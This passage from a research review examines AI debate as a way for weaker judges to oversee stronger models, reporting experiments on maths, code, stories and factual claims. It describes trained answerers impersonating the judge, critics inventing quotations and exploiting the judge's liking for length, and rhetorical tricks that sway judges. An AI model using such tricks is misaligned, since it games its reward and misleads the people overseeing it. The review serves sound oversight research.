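How easily a flaw can be exposed depends partly on the answerer's skill. Gupta and Joshi report that a model checking answers without a key recognised 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger one's. A better answerer can thus move its false answers from the second row of the table towards the third, and obfuscated arguments are an extreme case of this.

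A judge's preference for long or confident answers doesn't change the ranking of true and false answers if both benefit equally. In the easy-to-expose case, adding 0.1 to both rewards gives 0.4 for the true answer and 0.3 for the false one, so the true answer still ranks higher. But an honest answerer may have to admit uncertainty and so miss the bonus for confidence. If that bonus adds 0.15 to the false answer alone, its reward rises to 0.35, above the true answer's 0.3.

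Correcting for a known bias may not stop over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, found that correcting for length did not stop it and may have made it worse. This may be because length is only one of several features that training can exploit.

Who speaks last can also reverse the ranking of true and false answers. If the critic does, the answerer can't rebut an unfounded attack. Suppose the judge gives the final statement too much weight. In the easy-to-expose case, acceptance of the true answer might fall from 0.3 to 0.15, while acceptance of the false one, which the judge already distrusted, falls only from 0.2 to 0.18. The answerer then does better by lying. Letting the answerer reply would help if the judge can tell a sound reply from an evasive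 one. Otherwise, it gives a lying answerer another chance to explain away a real flaw.

Some errors go unchallenged because both players make them. If both copies of a model read every condition as a promise, the answerer says "breach" and the critic criticizes something else, perhaps arguing that the stop was too short to matter. Neither mentions that the contract contains no promise. The critic therefore can't make the honest critique in the table, and the false answer's reward depends on how well it holds up against weaker critiques.

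Even a critic that can recognize the truth may gain nothing by pointing it out. If the judge also reads conditions as promises, the critic may lose votes by denying that there was a promise and win more by arguing about the length of the stop. This is a particular risk when the judge is another copy of the same model.

Designers can estimate the probabilities in the table only for questions whose answers they know, such as the mathematics problems in the 2026 debate-training experiments. They can also use known answers to correct the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and a correct one. Using the correct checker at every tenth step largely repaired the runs that had levelled off. The runs that had collapsed needed it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing whatever feature the faulty checker rewarded, alongside correct reasoning.

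## Experiments that train debaters on problems with known answers

To test debate, researchers use problems with known answers, which they hide from the judge and use only to check the results. They can measure how often the model answers correctly and how often the judge's verdicts are right, and one can improve without the other. The model's accuracy matters most if it will later work without a critic or a judge.

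Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that training debaters made a judge more accurate. They say an earlier attempt by Anthropic (2023) produced no significant gain. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge could not read. As the debaters improved, they quoted the stories more, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Accuracy did not rise with consultancy, in which a model learned to argue for its assigned answer unopposed. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, since the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after debates and 75 per cent when it read speeches for both answers by models that had not seen each other's arguments.

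The researchers assigned the answers in this experiment, so it could not test whether debate makes a model choose better ones. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that in August 2026.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so the judge had to assess a stronger model, as people would have to do with a very capable AI.

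The model played both answerer and critic and could reason privately in each role, but the judge saw only the finished solution and the critique. The judge's eight votes on the final answer set the rewards *r* and 1 − *r*, as in the contract example. For comparison, other runs rewarded the answerer using the judge's votes without a critic, or using the answer key (RLVR).

| Source of the answerer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
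|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The two-point gain is small but probably real. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

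Comparing the peaks understates the benefit of debate. As training continued past the peak, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off near its highest value with one. A designer without an answer key would not know to stop at the 72.6 per cent peak.

Some of this stability may come from training the answerer less. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the answerer's solutions, so the answerer had less chance to learn tricks in the same number of steps. But accuracy levelled off after about 40 per cent of the training and stayed there, which suggests that the critic did more than delay the decline.

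The researchers also matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, to see whether the players were still improving or just cycling through the same strategies. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the answerer for about the first 40 per cent, with no clear sign of cycling. The test could have missed a slow cycle, because it only matched versions that were close together in training.

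To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose the judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones. The coefficient is

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 87 times, and the coefficient is 0.69. If the answerer then learns to make the judge accept 68 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the judge is still right 71 times, but the coefficient drops to 0.15 because the judge now accepts nearly everything. In the actual experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

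### Tricks that work on every problem

Without a critic, the answerer learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. Thirty per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time, and by 60 per cent of the way through, it almost always did. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the answerer did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

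Rewards from the judge were almost as high on held-out problems as on training problems, whereas with RLVR there was a large gap. This may be because a comment that impersonates the judge can work on any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, the answerer exploited the judge sooner, but majority-vote training became more stable on small sets.

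Replacing the judge may only partly help. Zhou took wrong answers that had fooled one judge and showed them to a strict panel of models from three families, which still accepted 55 per cent of them. The consultants in the short-story experiment had more trouble persuading an unfamiliar judge. Arnesen and colleagues compared win rates before the original judge with win rates before another model. The correlation was 0.51 for consultants and 0.98 for debaters, who had apparently learned more broadly convincing arguments.

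### Keeping the critic in check

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and because the judge favoured long arguments, the critic soon won on almost every problem. In a post about the research, they add that the answerer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, the answerer gets almost no reward whether its answer is right or wrong, so it has little to learn from.

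To fix this, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. This kept the game balanced, but it may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think players trained through debate will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

Even with the limit, the critic did not stay honest. Its standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for votes against the answerer. It pointed out steps the answerer had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic told to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

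Kenton and colleagues consider a dishonest critic acceptable in principle, because after training they would keep only the answerer's first response. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who looks for flaws as aggressively as possible. They are less happy with how it argued in practice, where it used capital letters and claimed to find catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

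Two further experiments tested whether the critic could do better. Both kept the answerer fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic. In the first, the critic was rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In the second, it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, which meant defending correct answers as well as refuting wrong ones, and it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently learn to recognise good solutions but had difficulty convincing the judge. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may seldom have changed its initial opinion.

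*RLAC* (2025) describes a way to avoid rewarding unfounded criticism. The critic names one requirement that it expects the answer to fail, such as a particular test of a program, and an external validator checks it. The critic earns a reward only if the validator confirms the failure, and the answerer earns one if the critic cannot find a failure. This method doesn't need a full list of requirements in advance, but it does need a way to check each criticism. It is easy to check whether a program crashes on a certain input, but hard to check a disputed reading of a contract.

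### An even weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The answerer exploited the weakened judge faster, and a single critique gave less protection. Adding a reply from the answerer raised its accuracy to nearly the level reached with the standard judge and a critique alone. Early experiments with the standard judge had shown no benefit from a reply.

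Letting the answerer reply did not make the exchange more civil or honest. When the critic had the last word, it regularly invented quotations or falsely accused the answerer of misreading the problem. The answerer used bold type, capitals and accusations of its own when it could reply. Even so, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when there was a reply, and the answerer's original solutions were better.

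Some simpler remedies failed with the standard judge. When the judge was asked to choose between two solutions, the answerer exploited it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the answerer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

Training also overcame instructions to give wrong answers. An answerer with these instructions started with much lower accuracy but reached about the usual peak, with or without a critic. This was a mild test, since the model only had to learn to ignore a prompt. A tendency to deceive that came from earlier training might be harder to remove.

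### Better answers and worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent project that trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on an easier set of mathematics problems. The judge was a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Answers improved in every run, and debate's results fell between those of the judge alone and those of RLVR. But the judge increasingly rejected correct answers, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When the critic could speak twice, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final statement, to which the answerer could not reply. With a stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly. Answers can still improve in this situation if the judge rejects false answers more often than true ones, as in one version of the invented shipping dispute.

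Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems explains much of the difference between the two projects. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which they believe led the project to restrict the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or pieces of words. Their own model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. The Qwen critic could also write several times as much as theirs, which may have contributed to the difference. The Qwen project's published comparison used one random seed, so its ranking of the methods is tentative.

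Debate training can also fail altogether. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models in prover-estimator debate, in which the critic assigns a probability to each part of the answerer's argument. They updated the critic every round and the answerer every fifth round to give the critic time to adapt, as the theory requires. The players still settled on strategies that exploited the critic's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training, and argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the failure. But their critic sometimes failed to produce a valid probability before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about more capable models.

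### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, studied the same game without training a model. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and then 50 critiques of every answer. The judge, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, read each answer with one critique and replied "yes" or "no" to whether the answer was correct. The answer's score was the judge's probability of replying "yes".

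The researchers then simulated an answerer that draws *n* of the 50 answers at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-*n*. If *k* is an answer's rank, counted from the lowest score, the answerer selects it with probability

(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With *n* = 10, the top answer has an 18 per cent chance of selection, compared with 2 per cent for a random choice. The critic can select in the same way, but keeps the critique that lowers the score most. The answerer then chooses between answers based on their average scores after the critic's selection. Increasing *n* for one player at a time shows which player's effort makes a difference. With replies included, one question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

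The questions came from programming, visual puzzles and Lean proofs, where a computer can check the answers. On the programming questions, selecting answers by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic that had only been given instructions reversed the decline. Letting the critic select its most damaging critiques did not measurably change accuracy on any of the three tasks. A reply from the answerer helped with programs and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs, where using the same amount of text for more reasoning before answering worked better.

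The results behind these averages varied widely between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, selecting stronger critiques helped because they were more likely to include a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. On another question, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting them lowered accuracy.

Arcadia Alignment counts one critique as a successful counterexample even though it miscalculated the answer. The question asked for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with equal branches, and the answerer had guessed a formula. For two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because one step reaches the first tip, and each later attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, adding four on average. A weak critique calculated 6 and so found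 no error in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59 per cent chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does fail in this case, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it did so by relying on a wrong calculation.

### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at how the judge uses a critique, without training or selecting anything. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged it after either consultancy, in which the answerer defended its answer alone, or debate, in which a critic also took part and was free to agree with the answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

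They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. In the notation used above for the Matthews coefficient, it is the average of

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN).

The hypothetical judge whose coefficient fell from 0.69 to 0.15 would fall from 0.85 to 0.50 on this measure. The table gives the gain from debate in hundredths. Its last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem instead of just summarising what the debaters wrote.

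| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

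In the first three pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake. In the other two pairings, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

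Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and five cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

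Individual debates make the second condition plausible. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a task about building a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. The answerer's program did not account for the minimum possible sum, 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the minimum and gave a case that violated it, a tree of three points with a sum of 3. The judge then worked out that the minimum for that case was 5 and rejected the program.

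In another debate, the critic correctly noted that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge made a table of checks, but the row for *n* = 0 relied on a special case that the program did not contain, and the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

A critic adds less if the judge is already good. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-122B debates to a judge of the same size as the debaters, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Debate did as well as before, but the new judge was much better at assessing answers after consultancy. Simplifying the original judge's instructions had a similar effect, reducing the gain to 7.3 points. Comparisons that use a badly instructed judge can therefore exaggerate what debate contributes.

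Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94 to 99 per cent of the time. A reply did help in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a weakened judge, but the two results are compatible. Training had already taught that critic to invent quotations, and a critic with no incentive to mislead gives the answerer less to correct.

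### Does the critic need training?

If an untrained critic is enough, designers could train only the answerer and avoid most of the difficulty of balancing two players. Arcadia Alignment found that instructions alone produced an adequate critic on most questions. But Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and conclude that training the critic alongside the answerer is essential.

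| | Kenton and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How answers improve | Reinforcement learning over many steps | Selection from 50 existing answers |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with private reasoning | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, without private reasoning |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning and eight votes | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, with a one-word verdict |
| Critiques of each answer | One | 50 |
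| Evidence about untrained critics | Preliminary runs, reported without figures | Main comparison, on 28 selected questions |

Neither result is conclusive. Kenton and colleagues used the more realistic method, but they give frozen critics only one sentence and group them with another variation, debates that could end in a draw. They also used critics available through an API, so the critic may have differed from the answerer in ability as well as in training. Arcadia Alignment measured the effect directly but considers its result inconclusive. Stronger selection leaves fewer answers and critiques to average over, so noise could hide a small benefit.

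Averaging may also have made the untrained critic look better than it would in a real debate. Its score for each answer was the mean over 50 critiques, which reduces the effect of any one lucky or clumsy critique. In a follow-up analysis posted in reply to Arcadia Alignment's results, averaging over more critiques improved answers greatly, while choosing the most hostile ones helped only on programming questions that included a reply. An answerer in training usually faces one critique at a time. Reinforcement learning also does some averaging over thousands of problems, but more slowly.

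The most important difference is probably that reinforcement learning can change the answerer's behavior more than best-of-*n* can. Best-of-*n* can select only answers that the original model would write, and it selects separately for each question. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common, as it did with impersonating the judge. An untrained critic may handle ordinary mistakes well but have no response to arguments that the answerer has developed specifically to get past it. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic may start to help only once the answerer has begun to exploit the untrained one.

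This would reconcile the two findings, but nobody has tested it directly. A fair test would train the same answerer against a frozen critic and against one that trains with it, starting both runs from the same model and continuing well past the point where accuracy levels off. It should also include a critic that trains only occasionally, which might keep up with the answerer while having less opportunity to learn to mislead the judge.

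### Why mathematics and code may flatter debate

In mathematics and programming, one small piece of evidence can refute a whole answer. For example, a single failing input proves that a program is wrong, and a judge can trace that input without being able to write the program. Most of the critiques that helped in these experiments were of this kind. A judge has no similar calculation for checking an objection that a historical account gives too much weight to one witness.

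The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could also solve about two-thirds of the mathematics problems itself, so it often had its own answer to compare with a misleading argument. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise on subjective questions. Their judge and debaters also came from the same family of models, so the gap between them may differ from the gap between people and a far more capable AI.

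Answer keys probably helped researchers design the experiments, even though they were not part of the reward. Kenton and colleagues say the game needs care and repeated adjustment. Anyone can recognize a critic that wins almost every debate as a warning sign, but designers need correct answers to establish that a limit of 150 words preserves accuracy or that numbered steps reduce it. Without an answer key, they would have to copy these settings from mathematics and hope that they suit the new task.

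Mathematics may make debate look worse than it is, because the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. The critic may then expose a real error without settling the question, and the judge has to work out the answer for itself. Elasky and colleagues found correct answers with faulty reasoning so often in trial debates that they stopped using mathematics problems marked only on the final answer. The pattern persisted on olympiad problems published in the preceding few months, so it is unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. They suggest marking each part of a solution against written criteria, so that an objection to one step counts directly.

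For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, in place of the correct answers. This could reveal when the trained models exploit errors that only the weaker judge makes, but it would miss a wrong answer if both judges favour that kind of answer.

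## Factual disputes without an answer key

The experiments on mathematics and code had correct answers to check against. When people disagree about a fact, such as whether a treatment works, researchers who want to test debate must first choose a stand-in for the truth. They can use a source text or expert consensus, and for a prediction they can wait for the outcome.

Checking an answer against a source text shows whether the two agree, but this is misleading if the text is false or ambiguous. Expert consensus shows what qualified people believe on the present evidence, but they can all make the same mistake. An outcome shows what happened, but it comes late, and one outcome is weak evidence about whether a forecast of 60 per cent was sensible.

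### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The main studies of this kind use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A story determines the facts of its own world, much as the rules of Go determine who won, but the person who wrote a question about the story can still be mistaken.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had writers argue for a correct and an incorrect answer and pick supporting excerpts. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the answers, with the whole passage available. The excerpts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. Because the writers had not responded to each other, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi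 and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement, but the arguments still did not improve accuracy.

Later studies hid the passage from the judge completely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recruited most of its debaters and judges from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the judge decided when to end the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. For each argument, a model wrote 16 drafts and another model chose the most persuasive. Both studies assigned the answers and compared debate with consultancy, where the assigned answer was wrong half the time.

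| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy with debate | With consultancy | Without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | People with limited access to the text | 72% | – | 75% (with excerpts) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
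| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The judges probably could not have achieved a perfect score. After each session, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the marked answer was correct. The debaters considered about 10 per cent of the answers completely arguable and another 3 per cent more likely wrong than right, which suggests a ceiling of about 92.5 per cent on the judges' accuracy. The judges had to work out which answer the question writer had marked, so on a badly written question they had to guess the writer's intention.

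The opponent seems to help mainly by producing evidence that the other side would leave out. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters. But in 52 per cent of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. GPT-4 was a poor test of this because it repeated its quotations and lied badly. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and 74 per cent when it defended the right one.

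Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they selected for persuasive arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The debate result is encouraging because measuring persuasion requires no answer key. However, the models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues note that earlier training had inclined the models towards honesty. Debaters trained by reinforcement learning to win may lose that inclination, so the advantage of defending the truth could shrink.

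### What a verified quotation proves

In both hidden-text studies, software marked quotations that matched the story word for word. This gave the judge a little ground truth about a text the judge had never seen.

Without a tool to verify quotations, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right. In their tests with a model as judge, accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote. It was highest when they could only quote, because any free argument gave the dishonest side more room to persuade. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study, excerpts also helped and arguments did not. Verification works only if the judge ignores unverified quotations, and model judges sometimes believed them despite instructions not to.

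Matching a quote to the text proves that the words are there, but not that they mean what the debater claims. Suppose a story contains the sentence "The captain swore he had never put into Lisbon, and he was lying." A debater could quote "he had never put into Lisbon" and have the quote marked as verified. The opponent can then quote the end of the sentence, and the judge only needs to read a dozen words to see who is right. This is close to what the theory of debate requires, which is that the debate reduce a large question to a small one the judge can answer.

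If the judge can read everything from the start, the opponent has less to reveal. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions that included images. According to Elasky and colleagues, the gains over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-text studies, and some were close to zero. They infer that part of the benefit in those studies came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. In their later debate-training study, Kenton and colleagues also describe the 2024 results as more mixed.

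### When both sides stick to the facts

Some disputes remain after every quotation has been verified. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied this case with four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had instructions to use only facts from the story but could interpret those facts freely. The 369 judges had not read the stories, and each judged one debate.

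In most debates, one side also used a rhetorical technique: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's thinking. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The figure is half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it used a technique and when its opponent did. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

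The average probably overstates the effect of these techniques in an arbitrary debate. Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. Averaging the figures puts overall accuracy near 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

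This is far below the 88 per cent that human judges reached in Khan and colleagues' debates. Liu and colleagues made the innocent suspects plausible by choosing the ones readers had most often suspected. The debaters also followed a fixed plan of what to argue, so the honest side could not search for the most damaging passage. The kind of question may matter as well, since one sentence can often settle what a character did, whereas identifying a culprit means weighing many true facts against one another. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that judges do better when they can find something close to a decisive quotation.

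### Public claims and the experts who label them

Judges have no prior opinion about an unfamiliar story, but many have strong opinions about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each person judged claims before and after hearing GPT-4o argue one side or both. One claim was that surgical masks stop airborne bacteria and viruses better than homemade cloth masks.

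| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges in debate finished about 10 points ahead of those in consultancy, but they had started 1.8 points ahead. Among the sceptics alone, the difference between the two final scores was not statistically significant. Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, and only 49 per cent of those judges kept their answer.

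The correct answers came from Check-COVID, a dataset in which experts had compared each claim with scientific journal articles, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those experts' reading of the literature. The experiment shows that debate moved both groups towards the experts' answers, but it cannot show that a sceptic who rejects those answers because they distrust the journals is wrong. Rahman and colleagues also removed claims whose truth was likely to change quickly. This made the answer key more dependable but excluded many of the cases in which a consensus is later overturned.

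On the COVID-19 claims, model judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, more often than the people they imitated. They agreed with those people on only about two-thirds of the claims. Replacing human judges with such models would bring verdicts closer to the expert labels, but it would not reproduce what the public thinks. A further test used model judges on climate claims from a similar dataset, Climate-FEVER.

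*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) runs trial-style debates on 120 claims from the same dataset. One model argues for the claim and another against it. They exchange evidence beforehand, and in each round they search a collection of research abstracts for whatever their case still lacks. Either side can ask for an expert witness, played by another model. The two advocates then swap sides and argue again, and three different models vote on the verdict.

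This system agreed with the expert labels on 81.7 per cent of the 120 claims, compared with 71.7 per cent for a simpler debate. A single call to GPT-5-mini with a set of retrieved abstracts scored 85.8 per cent. That is 103 correct answers against the system's 98, too small a difference to show that the single call is better. But this level of accuracy did not require the trial, which used about eleven times as much text as the simpler debate.

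Most of the improvement over the simpler debate came from new evidence. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed the repeated searches, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, but the three judges agreed more often. They had less evidence to disagree about and converged on wrong verdicts, so agreement among judges was again a poor indicator of accuracy.

Chowdhury and colleagues also scored a verdict of "inconclusive" as "supported", on the principle that a claim stands until someone refutes it. One of the judges often returned "inconclusive" on claims that the experts had marked as true, and the rule counted those verdicts as correct. The same debates would have produced a lower score if the burden of proof had been reversed.

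*Debating Truth* (2025) describes DebateCV, a system that omits most courtroom procedure. Two models argue over a claim using retrieved evidence, and a moderator trained on artificial debates decides the verdict. DebateCV beat methods without a debate on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, where success again meant matching the verdicts of human fact-checkers.

### Forecasts and delayed outcomes

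For a prediction, nobody needs to agree on the answer in advance. The judge can state a probability after the debate, and the event later shows how good that probability was. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule suits this well, although they used it for questions with known answers. A judge who gives probability *p* to the correct answer and extends the debate *t* times scores

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

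The second term is a small charge for taking up time. The first rewards honesty. If an event really has probability *q*, a judge who reports *p* can expect

*q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = *q*. Exaggerating in either direction lowers the average.

This score can differ sharply from accuracy. Judges of human consultancies chose the right answer 74 per cent of the time but averaged −1.24. They would have scored −1 by answering "50 per cent" at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the loss, and most of the rest came from confident mistakes. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

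Debaters can also be scored using the eventual outcome. Suppose the claim is that a vaccine will prevent at least half of hospital admissions among people over 70 next winter, the real chance of this is 60 per cent, and the judge starts at 50 per cent. The judge gives a probability before and after each statement, and the debater who made the statement earns log₂(after/before), where "before" and "after" are the probabilities the judge gave to what eventually happened.

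| Effect of the statement on the judge | Reward if the claim comes true | Reward if it does not | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the probability to 60% | 0.26 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| Raises the probability to 80% | 0.68 | −1.32 | −0.12 |

Overselling loses on average even though the judge believes it. This is a large improvement on a reward based only on the judge's opinion, which the more persuasive statement would always win.

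The drawback is that the reward is noisy. The oversold statement gets a higher reward whenever the claim comes true, which happens in six cases out of ten. If all questions were like this one, designers would need about 84 independent outcomes before the average difference in reward between the two statements was twice its standard error. They would also have to wait a winter for each reward. They could use past events instead, but then they would have to make sure the models had not already learned what happened.

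Someone must still decide what counts as the outcome. Hospital records show who was admitted, but estimating how many admissions the vaccine prevented requires a comparison with similar people who did not receive it. Part of the dispute can therefore return when it is time to settle the question.

### One claim with three answer keys

All three stand-ins can be applied to the vaccine claim. Suppose one debater argues that the vaccine will meet the target and the other that it won't. According to the trial report, the vaccine prevented 62 per cent of admissions, but few participants were over 70 and the trial ended before a new variant spread. Each debater can therefore support their case with accurate quotes from the report. A panel of nine specialists reads the same report, and six of them expect protection to fall below half. A year later, hospital records give an estimate of 52 per cent,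 with a plausible range from 41 to 61.

| Answer key | Answer it gives | Debater it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The trial report's main result | 62% prevented | The one who said yes |
| The panel's majority | Less than half prevented | The one who said no |
| The hospital estimate | 52% prevented | The one who said yes |

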